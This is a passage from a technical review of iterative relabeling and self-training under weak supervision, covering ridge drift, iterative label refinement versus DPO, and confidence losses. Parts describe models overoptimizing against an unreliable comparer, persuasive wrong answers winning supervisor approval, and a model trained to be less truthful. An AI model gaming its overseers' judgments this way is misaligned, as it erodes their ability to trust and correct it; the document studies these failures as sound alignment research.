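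This helps if the weak pattern is a mistake and hurts if it is part of the truth. Suppose the original labels contain 10 units of the strong pattern and 4 of the weak one. The table gives the squared error of the labels in each case.

| Rounds | Strong and weak patterns in the labels | Error if the weak pattern is a mistake | Error if it is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 and 4 | 16 | 0 |
| 1 | 9 and 2 | 5 | 5 |
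| 2 | 8.1 and 1 | 4.6 | 12.6 |
| 3 | 7.3 and 0.5 | 7.6 | 19.6 |
| 5 | 5.9 and 0.1 | 16.8 | 31.8 |

If the weak pattern is a mistake, two rounds remove most of the error, but further rounds weaken the strong pattern too. If the weak pattern is true, every round does harm. The student gives the same answers in both cases, so we can't tell from them which case applies.

Drift can also flip yes-or-no labels. Suppose a positive total means "yes", and on one example the strong pattern contributes 1 and the weak one −1.5. The total is −0.5, so the label is "no". After one round, the contributions are 0.9 and −0.75, so the total is 0.15 and the label becomes "yes".

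### Gains that turn into losses

Mobahi, Farajtabar and Bartlett (2020) proved the general result in *Self-Distillation Amplifies Regularization in Hilbert Space*. They choose a new λ each round so that the model fits its current labels to within a fixed tolerance. The factors therefore change, but weak patterns still shrink faster than strong ones in every round.

The process eventually collapses. The labels get smaller each round, until predicting zero for everything is within the tolerance. Mobahi and colleagues give a minimum number of rounds before this happens:

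(typical label size / allowed error − 1) / (largest eigenvalue / smallest eigenvalue)

If the labels are typically 100 times the allowed error and the eigenvalues range from 1 to 9, the model can go through at least 11 rounds.

Mobahi and colleagues also tested neural networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, starting from the datasets' original labels. Over about ten rounds, test accuracy rose and then fell. Training accuracy, measured against the original labels, declined over the rounds, so the networks were misclassifying more of the correctly labeled training images even while their test accuracy was still improving.

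### Removing noise and forgetting the signal

*Why Self-Training Helps and Hurts* (Wu, Yang and Sun, 2026) separates the useful part of this process from the harmful part in linear regression with more features than examples. The first model learns from labels with random noise. In each later round, the current model labels a fresh set of inputs and a new model trains on those labels.

Each round removes some of the noise from the first labels, which the researchers call denoising. It also removes some of what the first model learned correctly, which they call signal forgetting. In their simplest case, the truth depends on one direction in the data, which has variance s, while every other direction has variance 1. The share of the signal left after t rounds of relabeling is

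(s / (s + τ))ᵗ⁺¹

where τ is the number of features divided by the number of examples, minus 1. The error from the original noise shrinks faster, by a factor of 1/(1 + τ) per round.

The table applies their formulas with s = 25, τ = 1, a signal of size 1 and a noise variance of 5. Figures are rounded.

| Rounds of relabeling | Error from forgetting | Error from noise and resampling | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
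| 0 | 0.04 | 5.04 | 5.07 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 1.31 | 1.62 |
| 4 | 0.79 | 0.37 | 1.16 |
| 6 | 1.44 | 0.13 | 1.57 |
| 10 | 3.07 | 0.04 | 3.11 |

The best stopping point is after four rounds. By then, little noise is left to remove, and forgetting costs more than denoising gains.

When the truth depends on several directions, the model loses the weaker ones first. With τ = 1, five rounds leave 79% of the signal in a direction with s = 25, but only 9% in one with s = 2. The model could therefore lose a rare but important distinction while keeping the main one.

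Accuracy can also rise and then fall in neural networks. Wu and colleagues trained an image classifier on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images after changing 40% of the labels at random. Its test error fell from 47.7% to 43.6% after two rounds of relabeling, then rose to 45.0% by the fourth. With 80% of the labels changed, the error fell in all four rounds because there was more noise to remove.

The paper also proposes a way to choose the stopping point without ground truth. It compares the current model's predictions with the original noisy labels and corrects for the influence those labels had on the first model. In the paper's linear setting, the resulting error estimate becomes accurate as the dataset grows. But the proof assumes the noise is random. If a supervisor makes the same mistake on similar examples, a model that copies the mistake will match the original labels better, so the estimate could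 favor the wrong model.

### Why a second round is harder than the first

After one round, the labels already lie in the student's convex class. Projecting them onto it again changes nothing, so the disagreement theorem does not guarantee a further gain. Ridge regression keeps changing the labels only because its penalty shrinks them again each round.

The source of the remaining errors probably also makes the second round harder, though the experiments don't isolate the cause. The first round tends to correct the supervisor's mistakes that the student finds hard to imitate. Every mistake left in the new labels is an answer the student itself gave, so a fresh copy of the student, with the same pretraining and architecture, should find it easy to learn.

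In the table of 100 questions, the first student disagreed with the supervisor on 20, which marked those labels as worth checking. If a second student reproduces the first one's answers, it disagrees with none of the new labels, so all 30 remaining errors go unnoticed.

This would help explain why second rounds failed for EleutherAI and for Zhou and colleagues. It also fits OpenAI's finding that students copy a supervisor's mistakes more readily when both models use the same features.

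### Medical scans with errors that stayed in place

*SemiSAM-O1* (Zhang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tracked label quality over many rounds. The task was to outline the left atrium, a heart chamber, in MRI scans. Only one of the 75 training scans had an outline drawn by a person.

The procedure has four steps:

1. Use a large pretrained medical-image model to compare regions in each scan with the outlined example, and create rough labels for the other scans.
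2. Train a smaller model from scratch on the current labels, then have it relabel the scans.
3. For the 10% of scans where the smaller model is least certain, replace its labels with a weighted vote of the labels from the five most similar scans among the rest. The pretrained model measures the similarity.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3.

The researchers measured label quality with the Dice score, which is twice the area shared by two outlines divided by the sum of their areas (or volumes, for 3D scans). A perfect match scores 100%.

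| Labels | Dice score |
|---|---|
| Initial labels | 47.3% |
| After round 1 | 73.5% |
| After round 2 | 76.7% |
| Later rounds, up to round 8 | 76.4–76.7% |

The labels improved quickly, then stopped improving. Images of the model's predictions on test scans showed the same errors in the same places from the third round on. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, because the obvious errors were gone and the remaining ones were systematic. Training each model from scratch didn't remove these errors, since they were in the labels.

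The researchers did not report whether the model became more confident in these errors, so the experiment shows that the errors persisted but not that they grew stronger. The model also had room to improve, since its score on test scans peaked at 76.8%, compared with 88.2% for a model trained on human outlines for all the training scans.

Without the comparison between scans in step 3, the test score stayed at 45% to 46% in every round. The pretrained model's measure of similarity gave the smaller model information that its own predictions lacked, but this stopped helping after two rounds.

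### Harm that average accuracy hides

A relabeling round can raise average accuracy while making the labels for one group of examples much worse. In the earlier example of 10,000 yes-or-no labels, accuracy rose from 70% to 75%, but 500 of the 1,500 replacements changed correct labels to wrong ones. The average doesn't show whether those 500 errors were concentrated in one group.

Suppose the task is to decide whether comments are insulting, and 600 of the comments are in a dialect that the supervisor speaks and the student knows poorly. The supervisor labels 540 of these correctly. If all 500 harmful replacements fall in this group, the results are:

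| Comments | Number | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the dialect | 600 | 540 (90%) | 40 (7%) |
| All others | 9,400 | 6,460 (69%) | 7,460 (79%) |
| Total | 10,000 | 7,000 (70%) | 7,500 (75%) |

The next student would learn from dialect labels that are wrong 93% of the time. It would probably learn the errors as a rule because they are so consistent.

Checking a random sample of the replacements would show that about two thirds are right, so the problem would be easy to miss. Finding it requires comparing accuracy by group. The reviewer has to know which groups to compare, and a small group may have too few examples in the sample to give a reliable figure.

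### When the labels express what a person wants

Drift is a bigger problem when the labels are meant to teach a preference than a fact. The student may know the answer to a factual question from pretraining, but the right answer to a question of preference depends on what a particular person or organization wants, and the labels may be the only evidence of what that is.

Suppose a hospital wants its assistant to give exact survival statistics to patients who ask for them. Its staff label direct answers as better, but the student's pretraining favors gentle, vague ones, so the student might confidently label those as better instead. Replacing the staff's labels with the student's would remove the directness the hospital was trying to teach, and later rounds would further strengthen the student's preference for vague answers.

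The usual safeguards don't help much here. A high confidence threshold selects the cases where the student's prior is strongest. Training two students on separate halves of the data prevents them from copying individual labels, but both have the same pretraining, so they would tend to make the same replacements.

People make mistakes when labeling their own preferences. They get tired, misread answers and apply their standards inconsistently. Relabeling could correct some of these mistakes if the student's prior matches what the person usually wants. But a mistake and a deliberate exception can look the same in the data, like the weak pattern in the ridge example. Telling them apart requires asking the person or using other evidence about what they want.

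### Keeping the original labels in the mix

One way to limit drift is to keep the original labels in the training target. In the ridge example, suppose each new label is half the original label and half the student's latest prediction. If a share c of a pattern remains in the current labels, the share in the next round is

0.5 + 0.5 × d/(d + λ) × c

Repeating this shrinks each pattern to a stable size instead of to zero. With λ = 1, the strong pattern settles at 91% of its original size and the weak one at 67%. This protects the supervisor's mistakes as well as its deliberate exceptions.

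Lin, Liu and Zhou (2026), in *Robust Self-Training with Closed-loop Label Correction for Learning from Noisy Labels*, use a small set of correct labels to decide how much of each source to keep. Their method repeats these steps:

1. Train an image classifier on the current labels. Train a second output of the same network to predict the original noisy labels.
2. Use the second output to simulate a noisy label for each correctly labeled image.
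3. Train a small correction network to recover the correct label from the noisy label and the classifier's internal features.
4. Apply the correction network to the noisy dataset.
5. Set each new label to a weighted average of the original label and all the corrections made so far, with weights chosen on correct labels held out from step 3.

Lin and colleagues prove that the best possible weights never increase the labels' average loss from one round to the next, because a new correction that doesn't help can be given a weight of zero. In practice, the method has to estimate the weights from a limited number of correct labels, so the guarantee holds only approximately.

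The table shows final test accuracy on CIFAR-100 at the 60% noise setting, both with the weighted average and with only the latest correction.

| Type of error | Correct labels available | Latest correction only | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1,000 | 21.5% | 43.5% |
| Random | 5,000 | 47.1% | 50.7% |
| Confusion between related classes | 1,000 | 41.0% | 53.6% |
| Confusion between related classes | 5,000 | 60.4% | 63.2% |
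| Dependent on the image | 1,000 | 41.5% | 46.5% |
| Dependent on the image | 5,000 | 55.2% | 55.0% |

The average helped most when there were few correct labels, which is when a single correction network is least reliable. It made no real difference for image-dependent errors with 5,000 correct labels. Those errors are probably the most similar of the three to a weak supervisor's, since they depend on what the example looks like. The comparison removed the original labels and the earlier corrections together, so it doesn't show how much the original labels contributed on their own.

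The main benefit of the closed-loop method may be stability. With random errors and 1,000 correct labels, ordinary training peaked at 53.9% but fell to 29.7% by the end. The closed-loop method peaked at only 47.9% but ended at 43.5%. If the correct labels can also be used to choose when to stop, ordinary training might do better in this case.

### Correcting for the share of wrong labels

Another approach changes the loss so that the effects of wrong labels cancel out on average. *Self Iterative Label Refinement via Robust Unlabeled Learning* (Asano, Kozuno and Baba, 2025) applies it to yes-or-no classification. A language model first sorts the examples into a positive group P and a negative group N. Both contain mistakes, but P should have a higher share of truly positive examples.

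If those shares are known, the loss can correct for them. Suppose half of all examples are truly positive, with true positives making up 80% of P and 30% of N. The corrected loss is

0.7 × L(P, +) − 0.3 × L(P, −) − 0.2 × L(N, +) + 0.8 × L(N, −)

Here L(P, +) is the average loss on group P when every example in it counts as positive, and the other terms work the same way. For the loss from calling examples positive, true positives get a total weight of

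0.7 × 0.8 − 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.5

and true negatives get

0.7 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.7 = 0

On average, true negatives in P no longer push the classifier toward calling them positive. But the negative terms in the loss can cause overfitting, because a flexible model can keep lowering them without becoming more accurate. The method therefore adds a small penalty when either the positive or the negative part of the loss falls below zero.

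The trained classifier then sorts all the examples again, and its new groups become the input for the next round. Asano and colleagues ran five rounds. In one version, they used the exact shares of true positives, and in a more practical one, they estimated those shares from 50 labeled examples.

On three easier tasks, with initial labels from five small open models, accuracy generally rose over the rounds, and the version with 50 labeled examples was about as accurate in the end as the one with exact shares. On Romanian satire and the safety of chatbot answers, ordinary training on the initial labels did poorly. A method that kept only confident predictions also did poorly, probably because the initial labels were too inaccurate for confidence to identify the correct ones.

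The researchers also used labels from GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on three harder tasks: sentiment in posts about COVID-19, patents on green plastics, and how strongly molecules bind to a COVID-19 protein. For comparison, they had the language models criticize and revise their own answers, which helped slightly on sentiment but made the results worse on patents and proteins. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, began with fairly accurate answers, but revising them didn't improve them. The method using the corrected loss was less accurate than DeepSeek-R1 at first on sentiment and proteins, but became more accurate on both.

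Asano and colleagues report in the conference version that the refined classifier also helped with safety training for language models, and that the approach worked on text generation tasks.

The errors cancel only if the true positives in P resemble those in N, and likewise for the true negatives. A weak supervisor may violate this assumption. For example, if it marks every review containing "not" as negative, the positive reviews containing that word all end up in N. Knowing the overall share of mistakes doesn't reveal this pattern, so the classifier could still learn it.

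The method also becomes unstable when the two groups are too similar. If true positives make up 55% of P and 45% of N, the weights in the loss rise to 2.75 and 2.25, so small errors in the estimated shares have a large effect. On a fake-news task, the method improved little on initial labels that were about 60% accurate. But on the protein task, it improved on labels that were only about 55% accurate, so initial accuracy alone doesn't determine whether it will work.

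## Replacing a label only when the supervisor prefers the new one

Lin and colleagues' method needs correct labels to keep the relabeling on course. A weak supervisor can offer a cheaper check by judging which of two answers is better. In iterative label refinement, Ye and colleagues have the supervisor label the data once and then accept or reject each replacement that the student proposes. (The similarly named method of Asano and colleagues involves no such comparison.)

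### The steps of a round

1. Split the current dataset into two halves.
2. Finetune one copy of the pretrained student on each half.
3. Have each copy answer the questions in the other half, whose labels it has not seen. These answers are the proposals.
4. Show the supervisor the current label and the proposal for each question, and ask which is better.
5. Replace the label wherever the supervisor prefers the proposal, up to a share α of the dataset. If it prefers more proposals than that, use the ones it is most confident about.
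6. Finetune a fresh copy of the pretrained student on the whole revised dataset.

The next round returns to step 1 with the revised dataset and trains two new half-data copies, so the model from step 6 doesn't generate any later proposals. It shows how much progress the round made, and the one from the last round is the finished model.

The cap α limits the fraction of the dataset that can change in each round. With 4,000 answers and an α of 0.15, at most 600 can change, even if the supervisor prefers 1,000 of the proposals. In the next round, the supervisor compares each replacement with a new proposal, so it has a chance to undo a mistake.

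In the experiments with model supervisors, Ye and colleagues skipped pairs that hardly differed. They compared two math solutions only if the final answers differed, and two database queries only if the queries returned different results. For open-ended instructions, they turned each answer into a vector that represents its meaning and compared only the half of the pairs whose vectors were furthest apart.

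### Why comparing can be easier than answering

Someone who can't write a database query may still notice that one of two queries looks up an employee's salary when the question was about her age. Comparing two answers also shows the supervisor where they differ. If two math solutions agree until the third line, the supervisor only has to judge that line.

This advantage disappears for yes-or-no questions without explanations. Choosing between "yes" and "no" is the same task as answering the question, so a consistent supervisor would always keep its own label. The method is better suited to written answers, which give the supervisor something to check.

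### How accurate the comparisons have to be

Ye and colleagues state that label accuracy rises as long as the supervisor picks the better answer more than half the time. The exact condition also depends on the proposals. Let b be the number of proposals that would correct a wrong label, and h the number that would spoil a correct one. If the supervisor prefers the correct answer with probability t in both cases, then

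expected change in correct labels = bt − h(1 − t)

This is positive when

t > h / (b + h)

The threshold is one half when b and h are equal. It is lower when the proposals are more accurate than the labels, and higher when they are less accurate. Pairs in which both answers are wrong don't affect the count.

The invented figures below are for 1,000 proposals that differ from the current labels. In the later round, the labels have improved and are now better than the proposals.

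| | Early round | Later round |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals that would correct a label | 300 | 150 |
| Proposals that would spoil a label | 150 | 200 |
| Change if every proposal goes in | +150 | −50 |
| Change if the supervisor is right 60% of the time | +120 | +10 |
| Change if the supervisor is right 80% of the time | +210 | +80 |

In the early round, even a supervisor that is right 40% of the time would improve the labels. But one that is right 60% of the time improves them less than accepting every change would, because it rejects too many corrections. To do better than accepting every change, the supervisor's accuracy t must exceed b/(b + h), which is 67% in this round. In the later round, accepting every change makes the labels worse, and a supervisor must be right more than 57% of the time to avoid doing harm.

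The cap helps if the supervisor's most confident choices are right more often than its average choice. The accepted replacements should then be correct more often than t alone would imply.

### Small models as supervisors

Ye and colleagues produced the weak labels much as Burns and colleagues did, with a small model finetuned on the other half of each training set. They also trained a second copy of the small model to compare answers. Each of its training examples paired a correct answer with a worse one, which the first copy wrote at one of ten points during its training.

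The comparer had therefore learned from ground truth, which wouldn't exist for a task that nobody can judge. It had also learned from a small model's mistakes, and a much larger student may make subtler ones.

The experiments covered three tasks:

- GSM8K, the grade-school word problems
- BIRD, in which the model writes a database query to answer a question
- SaferPaca, a mixture of ordinary instructions and unsafe requests that the model should refuse

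| Task | Supervisor | Student | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Gemma 2B | Mistral 7B | Correct final answers |
| GSM8K | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 70B | Correct final answers |
| BIRD | Gemma 2B | Llama 3 70B | Queries that return the right result |
| SaferPaca | Gemma 2B | Mistral 7B | How often GPT-4o prefers the answer to a reference answer |

After ordinary finetuning on the weak labels, the student did better than its supervisor in all four settings, but well short of a copy trained on ground truth. The experiments tested whether the supervisor's comparisons could close some of that gap.

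### Direct preference optimization

Developers usually use comparisons to train a model further after finetuning it on example answers. They have people compare pairs of the model's outputs, then train it to produce the kind of output people prefer. Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a common method for that last step.

Suppose the supervisor prefers answer A to answer B. Let π be the probability the model now gives an answer, and π₀ the probability it gave before DPO. The loss for this pair is

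−log σ( β [ log(π(A)/π₀(A)) − log(π(B)/π₀(B)) ] )

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The loss falls as A becomes more likely relative to B. The constant β controls how far the model has to move. For σ to reach 0.9 with β = 3, the ratio of A's probability to B's only has to double. With β = 0.3, it has to grow about 1,500-fold. A large β therefore keeps the model close to where it started.

Ye and colleagues compared DPO with iterative label refinement, starting both from the same finetuned student and using the same kind of unreliable supervisor to compare answers. Refinement did better in all four settings. On GSM8K, it also improved the 70B student more than the 7B one.

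The table shows accuracy on GSM8K with the 2B supervisor and the 7B student. It includes five variants of DPO.

| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative label refinement | 36.47% | 37.38% | 38.51% | 37.88% |
| DPO | 35.91% | 35.20% | 34.62% | 34.12% |
| DPO on answers from two half-data models (sDPO) | 36.24% | 35.61% | 34.57% | 33.43% |
| DPO on comparisons with the weak labels (wsDPO) | 36.26% | 36.24% | 35.38% | 34.82% |
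| IPO, with protection against overfitting | 36.04% | 35.71% | 35.03% | 34.60% |
| cDPO, for noisy comparisons | 35.89% | 35.36% | 35.63% | 35.30% |
| rDPO, for noisy comparisons | 35.68% | 34.87% | 33.86% | 33.91% |

After one round, refinement led DPO by 0.6 points. By the fourth, the lead was 3.8 points, mostly because DPO had been getting worse. The reported uncertainty for one of the DPO scores was about 0.3 points, so the widening gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Refinement's dip in the fourth round could be.

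The researchers tried to make DPO work by sampling six answers to each question, forming three pairs from them and training only on the 15% of comparisons in which the comparer was most confident. Training on all the comparisons instead lowered accuracy after one round from 36% to 32%.

The wsDPO variant is the most informative control. It compares the student's answers with the weak labels, much as refinement does, but uses the comparisons in the DPO loss instead of editing the dataset with them. Its accuracy still fell over the four rounds, so better pairs alone were not enough to fix DPO.

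### Why DPO fell behind

Ye and colleagues blame overoptimization, in which a model gets better at scoring well with the comparer while getting worse at the task. A comparer that makes mistakes gives the model more to exploit.

The researchers tested this by varying β and the quality of the comparisons. When the comparisons were error-free, DPO improved the student, and a smaller β worked better because it let the model change more. With unreliable comparisons, a small β made the student worse, and only a narrow range of larger values gave any improvement.

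DPO starts from the finetuned student, which has learned many of the supervisor's mistakes. Unlearning them takes large changes, which are safe only if the comparisons are reliable. Refinement avoids this problem by starting again from the pretrained model, which has not learned those mistakes. After just one round of refinement, the new model's answers differed more from the original student's than the DPO model's did.

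The DPO loss can also reach zero when the preferred answer is not the most likely one. *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (2025) gives an example with three possible answers, of which the first is preferable to the second. A model that gives them probabilities of 0.2, 0 and 0.8 has a DPO loss of zero, even though it mostly produces the third answer, which was not part of the comparison. Finetuning on the first answer reaches zero loss only when that answer has a probability of 1. Finetuning on an accepted replacement therefore teaches the student to give that particular answer, while DPO teaches it only which of two answers to avoid.

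Refinement retrains from the pretrained model, while DPO continues from the finetuned one and uses a different loss, so the experiments don't show how much each difference matters. Running DPO on a student finetuned on the refined labels would help separate their effects. Ye and colleagues propose combining the methods this way, with refinement first, because the refined labels would leave DPO fewer mistakes to correct.

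Preference training can work even with a weak comparer. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) uses weak models directly as annotators and finds that their confident comparisons can align a stronger model well. Ye and colleagues also got better results from confident comparisons, but their student had already trained on weak labels, which probably made its task harder.

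### Removing the comparisons

Iterative label refinement would take less work if the supervisor didn't have to compare the student's proposed labels with the existing ones. To test a version without these comparisons, Ye and colleagues replaced a share α of the labels with the student's proposals in each round. Performance fell in all four settings.

The arithmetic above doesn't fully explain this, since blind replacement should help as long as the proposals are more accurate than the labels. The researchers suspect model collapse, in which models get worse after training on unfiltered model output. Zhou and colleagues' second student also got worse after training on more accurate labels that came from a model like itself. Replacing labels based on even an unreliable comparison worked better than replacing them without one.

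The student's own behavior can sometimes take the supervisor's place. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, replace labels during reinforcement learning on competition math. The model attempts each problem several times and earns a reward when its answer matches the label. The method replaces the label with the model's most common answer if two conditions hold:

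- The share of attempts that reach the most common answer has been rising over training.
- The current most common answer is also the one that has come out on top most often so far.

In one experiment, the researchers replaced half of the labels on 800 problems with text the model was unlikely to produce. Average accuracy on six math tests was 36.1% with those labels and 44.9% with the replacement rule. The rule also helped when the wrong labels were the model's own mistakes.

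Half of the labels here were correct, and learning from them also made the model better at the mislabeled problems. A weak supervisor's mistakes are more systematic, so a model trained on its labels might give its most common answer more and more often even though that answer is wrong.

### Changing the cap and the quality of the comparisons

Ye and colleagues tried four values of α on GSM8K: 5%, 15%, 20% and 30%. At 5%, label accuracy improved too slowly. The other three eventually brought the labels to a similar accuracy, but the higher values made the student's performance less stable from round to round. They chose 15% and used it on the other tasks without further tuning.

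The quality of the comparisons mattered much more. Label accuracy on GSM8K rose gradually over the rounds with the unreliable comparer. The labels approached or passed the accuracy of a student trained on ground truth when the comparer was error-free, checking both answers against ground truth.

An error-free comparer never replaces a correct label with a wrong one, so the labels can become more accurate than the student that writes them. Suppose the student gets a hard problem right on one attempt in four. Over enough rounds it will probably propose the correct answer, and the comparer will then keep it. An unreliable comparer can replace the correct answer with a wrong one in a later round.

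This makes the method well suited to use with techniques that help people judge AI output. If the comparisons improve, so do the labels in the dataset, and every later student can learn from them.

### Time-limited people as supervisors

Small models may not make the same mistakes as people, so Ye and colleagues repeated the comparison with online workers. The workers wrote answers to 1,000 instructions from the Alpaca dataset, such as a request to explain a concept. They had one to two minutes for each answer and were not allowed to look anything up. The student was Llama 3 70B.

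Workers made 1,000 comparisons for refinement and another 1,000 for DPO in each of two rounds, spending 30 seconds to a minute on each comparison. The researchers used only comparisons in which the worker was at least moderately confident. They set α to 0.1, so no more than 100 labels could change in a round.

Workers preferred the student's answer with at least moderate confidence on more than 20% of the questions in both rounds. In one case, someone had explained "random forest" as a forest missing from maps. The student correctly described it as a machine-learning method that combines many decision trees, and its answer replaced the human one after another comparison.

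Refinement improved the student in both rounds and ended ahead of DPO. DPO improved quickly and then leveled off when β was small, and improved slowly when β was large. The researchers collected DPO's comparisons on answers from a model trained with β = 0.1 and reused them for the other values, which may have slightly disadvantaged those runs.

The workers chose fewer of the student's answers in the second round. Ye and colleagues offer two explanations. The student's answers may have become too complex to judge in under a minute, or the student may not have been good enough to keep improving on the existing labels. The first round may also have used up the easiest improvements, although the cap left out many of the replacements the workers preferred.

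The study is a fairly easy test of weak supervision. Its results most resembled those from the model experiments with unreliable labels and reliable comparisons, which suggests that the workers could judge these answers well even in a hurry. Being short of time is also different from lacking ability, because someone who misreads a question in 30 seconds might get it right in five minutes, but extra time won't help a person who can't follow the answer at all.

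GPT-4o scored the finished models by comparing their answers with reference answers. The workers' answers were generally shorter than ones written by GPT-4, so some of the improvement may come from answers being longer and more polished, not more accurate.

### Mistakes that the supervisor approves

The supervisor's veto protects the dataset from errors that the student's confidence doesn't reveal. In the earlier hospital example, the staff could reject the student's vague answers and keep their own direct ones. Likewise, a supervisor who speaks a dialect can reject the student's misreadings of it.

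The veto fails when the supervisor makes the same mistake as the student. Suppose both calculate a 20% discount followed by a 10% discount as 30% off, when the correct figure is 28%. If the label is correct, the student may propose changing it to 30%, and the supervisor will accept the change. On 100 such problems, the student might propose wrong answers to replace 40 correct labels and correct answers to replace 10 wrong ones. A supervisor that picks the correct answer only 20% of the time would then accept 32 of the wrong answers and 2 of the correct ones. High accuracy on other problems could hide this, and confirmation bias can strengthen the mistake in later rounds.

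A wrong answer can also win because it is persuasive. Refinement puts less pressure on the student to persuade than methods that directly reward it for winning comparisons. But selection still favors answers that appeal to the supervisor, and the next student learns from them. After six rounds, a label may be the supervisor's favorite of up to seven answers. If the supervisor likes confident explanations, the dataset will gradually fill with them, whether or not they are right.

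Peer prediction is an alternative to asking a weak judge which answer is correct. The idea comes from game theory, and it scores an answer by how well it helps predict the answers of others. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) applies it to a model with 8 billion parameters that had been deliberately trained to be less truthful. Training the model again with rewards based on peer prediction recovered most of the lost truthfulness, even though the model that computed the rewards had only 135 million parameters. In the paper's evaluations, the method resisted deception better as the gap between the models grew, whereas direct judging required a strong and trusted judge.

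### Other ways to train on weak feedback

Ye and colleagues tested only DPO, and they caution that their findings may not extend to proximal policy optimization (PPO). PPO trains a separate reward model on the comparisons, then uses reinforcement learning to raise the reward of the student's new answers.

*Ultra-DPO* (2026) provides some indirect evidence that the two approaches can behave differently. On a dataset of human preferences, a model trained with DPO kept getting better at predicting which answer people preferred, but the quality of its own answers peaked and then declined as it moved away from the starting model. With GRPO, a relative of PPO, reward and answer quality rose together across the range tested. DPO did better than GRPO while the model was close to its starting point. The dataset did not come from a deliberately weak supervisor, so these results don't show whether reinforcement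 learning would beat refinement under Ye and colleagues' conditions.

Researchers also disagree about how well reinforcement learning tolerates wrong labels. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) replaced correct answers with the model's own most common wrong ones. Most models did almost as well with up to 30% of the labels wrong. Qwen models tolerated up to 70% on math and science but did worse at 50% on graph problems, as did Llama models. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that some earlier studies found robustness because some of their supposedly wrong labels were correct. On truly noisy data, two techniques for stabilizing training did no better than plain GRPO. If that is right, correcting the labels first could be worth the effort.

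A supervisor that can't reliably choose between two answers may still be able to give useful advice. Jin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, have the weak model criticize the student's answer, perhaps by pointing out a missing condition, and the student then revises it. With Phi-4-mini as the critic and Phi-4-14B as the student, they measured how often at least one of 16 attempts was right:

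| Method | GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | IFEval (following precise instructions) |
|---|---|---|
| No critique or revision | 83.8% | 77.8% |
| Revision after a critique of each answer | 90.4% | 90.8% |
| Revision after one harmful critique, reused | 83.3% | 88.0% |

For the last row, the researchers looked for a critique that had turned a correct answer into a wrong one and applied it to all 16 answers. On the science questions, this eliminated the benefit, so the content of the critique mattered. On IFEval, most of the gain remained, which suggests that much of it came from having a second try.

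Jin and colleagues then trained students to answer as if they had received a helpful critique. They kept a critique only if it was relevant and the revised answer was correct. Checking the second condition requires ground truth, which iterative label refinement doesn't use after the supervisor's own training. Average accuracy on IFEval rose from 61.6% to 68.7%. On 121 held-out science questions, a smaller student's accuracy rose from 38.2% to 42.7% after six passes through the data, then fell to 39.3% after ten.

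## Relabeling compared with a confidence term in the training loss

Relabeling gives the student's answers more influence by changing the labels in the dataset. The auxiliary confidence loss has a similar effect during training without changing the dataset. Burns and colleagues introduced it for weak-to-strong training, and the loss gave their best results on the language tasks.

### How the loss works

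For a yes-or-no question, let f be the probability the student gives to "yes" and w the weak label. The student's hardened prediction, ŷ, is 1 if f is above a threshold t and 0 otherwise. The loss is

(1 − α) · CE(f, w) + α · CE(f, ŷ)

where CE is cross-entropy:

CE(f, y) = −[y log f + (1 − y) log(1 − f)]

The first term rewards the student for matching the supervisor, and the second rewards it for becoming more confident in the answer it already favors. The constant α, between 0 and 1, sets their relative weight.

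In the formula for CE, the target y only multiplies the logarithms, so two targets can be averaged before calculating the loss. The whole expression equals

CE(f, (1 − α)w + αŷ)

The student therefore learns as if someone had replaced each weak label with this mixture just before the training step.

Burns and colleagues raised α steadily from 0 over the first 20% of training, so the student's earliest answers had little influence. After that, α stayed at 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others.

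They also set the threshold t separately for each batch, so that exactly half of the hardened predictions were "yes". In a batch with probabilities of 0.55, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9, a threshold of 0.5 would turn all four into "yes", while the batch rule turns the first two into "no". The batch rule stops the student from satisfying the second term by answering "yes" to everything.

The rule assumes that half of the correct answers are "yes", which was roughly true of these datasets. In random batches of 32, though, the number of true "yes" answers differs from 16 by about two on average, so the rule would give even a perfect student about two wrong hardened predictions per batch. The rule made little difference for most pairs of models and datasets, but it helped significantly in a few settings.

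### An older loss for noisy labels

The mixed target comes from work on image recognition. Reed, Lee and colleagues (2014), in *Training Deep Neural Networks on Noisy Labels with Bootstrapping*, trained networks on a weighted average of the given label and the network's current prediction. They contrasted this with earlier methods that generate new labels in an outer loop around training, which is how relabeling works. (Their "bootstrapping" is unrelated to OpenAI's chain of increasingly large models.)

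Reed and colleagues tried a hard version, which uses the network's top answer, and a soft version, which uses its probabilities. They warned that a network that gives its labels too little weight could end up learning its own errors. In their best settings for handwritten digits with some labels changed by a fixed rule, the network's own answer got a weight of only 0.2 in the hard version and 0.05 in the soft one. The hard version helped a lot there, and the soft version only slightly. In recognizing emotions from faces, the hard version raised accuracy from 85.3% to 86.8%, and the soft version raised it to 85.6%.

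The largest gain was in detecting people in photographs where many were unmarked. Ordinary training penalizes a network for detecting an unmarked person. The hard version raised average precision, a measure of detection quality, from 30.9% to 44.6%. But a simpler rule that ignored the network's four most confident locations in each image reached 44.1%, so most of the benefit may have come from reducing the influence of wrong labels.

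In a paper separate from their study of confirmation bias, Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019) adapted this loss by estimating which labels are wrong. Networks tend to fit correct labels before wrong ones, so a high loss during training suggests that a label is wrong. Their method sorts the losses into two overlapping groups, estimates the probability that each example is mislabeled, and uses that probability to correct the loss with the network's prediction.

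### A disagreement under each method

Suppose the weak label gives "yes" a probability of 0.2, and the student gives it 0.9. The push on the student's log-odds is proportional to the target minus the student's current probability. A negative push lowers the student's probability, moving it toward the supervisor's.

| Method | Target for "yes" | Push |
|---|---|---|
| Plain finetuning | 0.2 | −0.7 |
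| Confidence loss, α = 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.3 |
| Confidence loss, α = 0.75 | 0.8 | −0.1 |
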